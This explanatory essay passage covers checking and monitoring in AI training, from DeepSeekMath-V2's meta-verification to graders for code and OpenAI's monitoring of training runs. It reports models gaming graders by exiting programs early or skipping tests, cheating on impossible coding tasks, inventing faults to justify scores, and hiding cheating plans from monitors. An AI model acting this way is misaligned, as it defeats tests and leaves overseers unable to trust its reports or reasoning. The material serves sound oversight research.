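*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a system that uses more computation when a verdict is hard to reach. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a program like Lean can't check directly. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. DeepSeek then trained a checker to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the checker's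 score and the mathematicians'.

If the experts gave a proof 0.5, the checker could get full marks under this reward by giving the same score and inventing a fault to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second check, called *meta-verification*, to judge whether the faults in a critique existed and justified the score. It multiplied the reward by this judgment, so a correct score with a worthless critique received no reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so they would not reflect any faults it missed.

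As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and people needed more time to label new proofs. DeepSeek replaced them with a procedure in three steps:

1. The checker writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. Each critique that reports a fault gets m meta-checks, and it counts as valid if most of them agree.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a valid fault, it gets 1. Otherwise DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

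The amount of checking rises with the number of critiques that report faults. With n = 8 critiques and m = 5 checks of each critique that reports faults, a proof takes 8 model calls if no critique reports faults and 38 if six do. Shao and colleagues report that the procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training and that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

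Discarding unclear proofs saves money, but it removes some of the hardest cases from the training data. The checker may then learn least about the proofs where it most needs training. Sending some of those cases to experts would be a good use of a small budget for human review.

DeepSeek also used heavy checking when the finished model solved problems. For the hardest ones, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping when one passed all 64 checks. If one critique has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 independent critiques would find it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they would find it only 47% of the time. Critiques by the same model aren't fully independent, however. Human experts confirmed that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.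 Few users would pay for thousands of checks on an ordinary question, but the labels that DeepSeek produced with extra computation in training improve every later proof.

### Strict graders and quiet reviewers

A check that works well in training may work poorly in deployment. Trębacz and colleagues train OpenAI's deployed code reviewer separately from the graders that score code during training. The graders should catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can be over-sensitive because no engineer has to read their false alarms. They also have extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the author wanted. A deployed reviewer often has to work with incomplete instructions and unfamiliar conventions, and people have to deal with its false alarms.

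The difference is largest on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and only one is correct. A lenient grader that accepts 10% of wrong attempts will reward 1.5 of them on average, more than the one correct attempt. A strict grader that accepts 1% of wrong attempts and rejects 30% of correct ones will reward an average of 0.15 wrong attempts and 0.7 correct ones. On an easy problem with 15 correct attempts, even the lenient grader will reward only 0.1 wrong attempts on average.

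Models may also cheat more when a task is hard, which is another reason for strict grading. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. But strictness has a drawback in training too. In the example, the strict grader rejects the only correct attempt 30% of the time, and when it does, the model learns nothing useful from the problem.

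Trębacz and colleagues warn that using the same checker in training and deployment could make it fail in both. A generator that learns to score well with the checker may write overly cautious or stylized code, which is harder for people to review. If the same checker then reviews that code in deployment, it will approve the habits it rewarded in training.

### Monitoring training runs

A model can also learn to cheat its grader, and once a trick earns a reward, training makes it more common. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes how OpenAI watched for this in 2025 while training what was then its most advanced model. The weaker GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and actions on programming tasks.

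The model found two tricks that spread to nearly every task. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions and final answers. The difference was largest for the early exit, at 93% compared with 40%. When staff noticed a trick, they fixed the flaw that allowed it, and its use fell sharply. One discovery could therefore stop training from rewarding a trick many more times, which makes monitoring in training an unusually good use of resources.

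Baker and colleagues also tried lowering a less advanced model's reward whenever the monitor found it planning to cheat. A small amount of this training made the model more capable without increasing its cheating, but with too much, it learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. They recommend not training strongly against the monitor, even if this means accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model. The Qwen team's success in penalizing suspicious shortcuts doesn't remove this worry, because any cheating the monitor misses isn't counted. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor finds might push a model toward tricks the monitor can't detect, though Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this.

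According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring used to focus on frontier training runs and internal use, and didn't cover every run with tools. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This brings checks closer to the moment an agent acts, which matters because an agent with tools can do damage while it is still in training.

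OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers, compared with an estimated 0.8% or so for Anthropic's deployment classifiers. If a developer spent $100 million on generating attempts during training, monitoring them would cost $20 million. Spread over 10 billion later answers, that is $0.002 each, the same price as the automated check in the opening example. Safeguards can also cause delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and security. It held back some larger runs for longer, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one of them restarted on August 28.

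In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehavior and says monitoring gives it a broad view of what its models do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If training halved the misbehavior itself, fewer cases would need an expensive investigation in deployment. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning. The drop in flags may therefore partly reflect misbehavior that the monitors missed, and the 95% detection rate from 2025 may be too optimistic for newer models.
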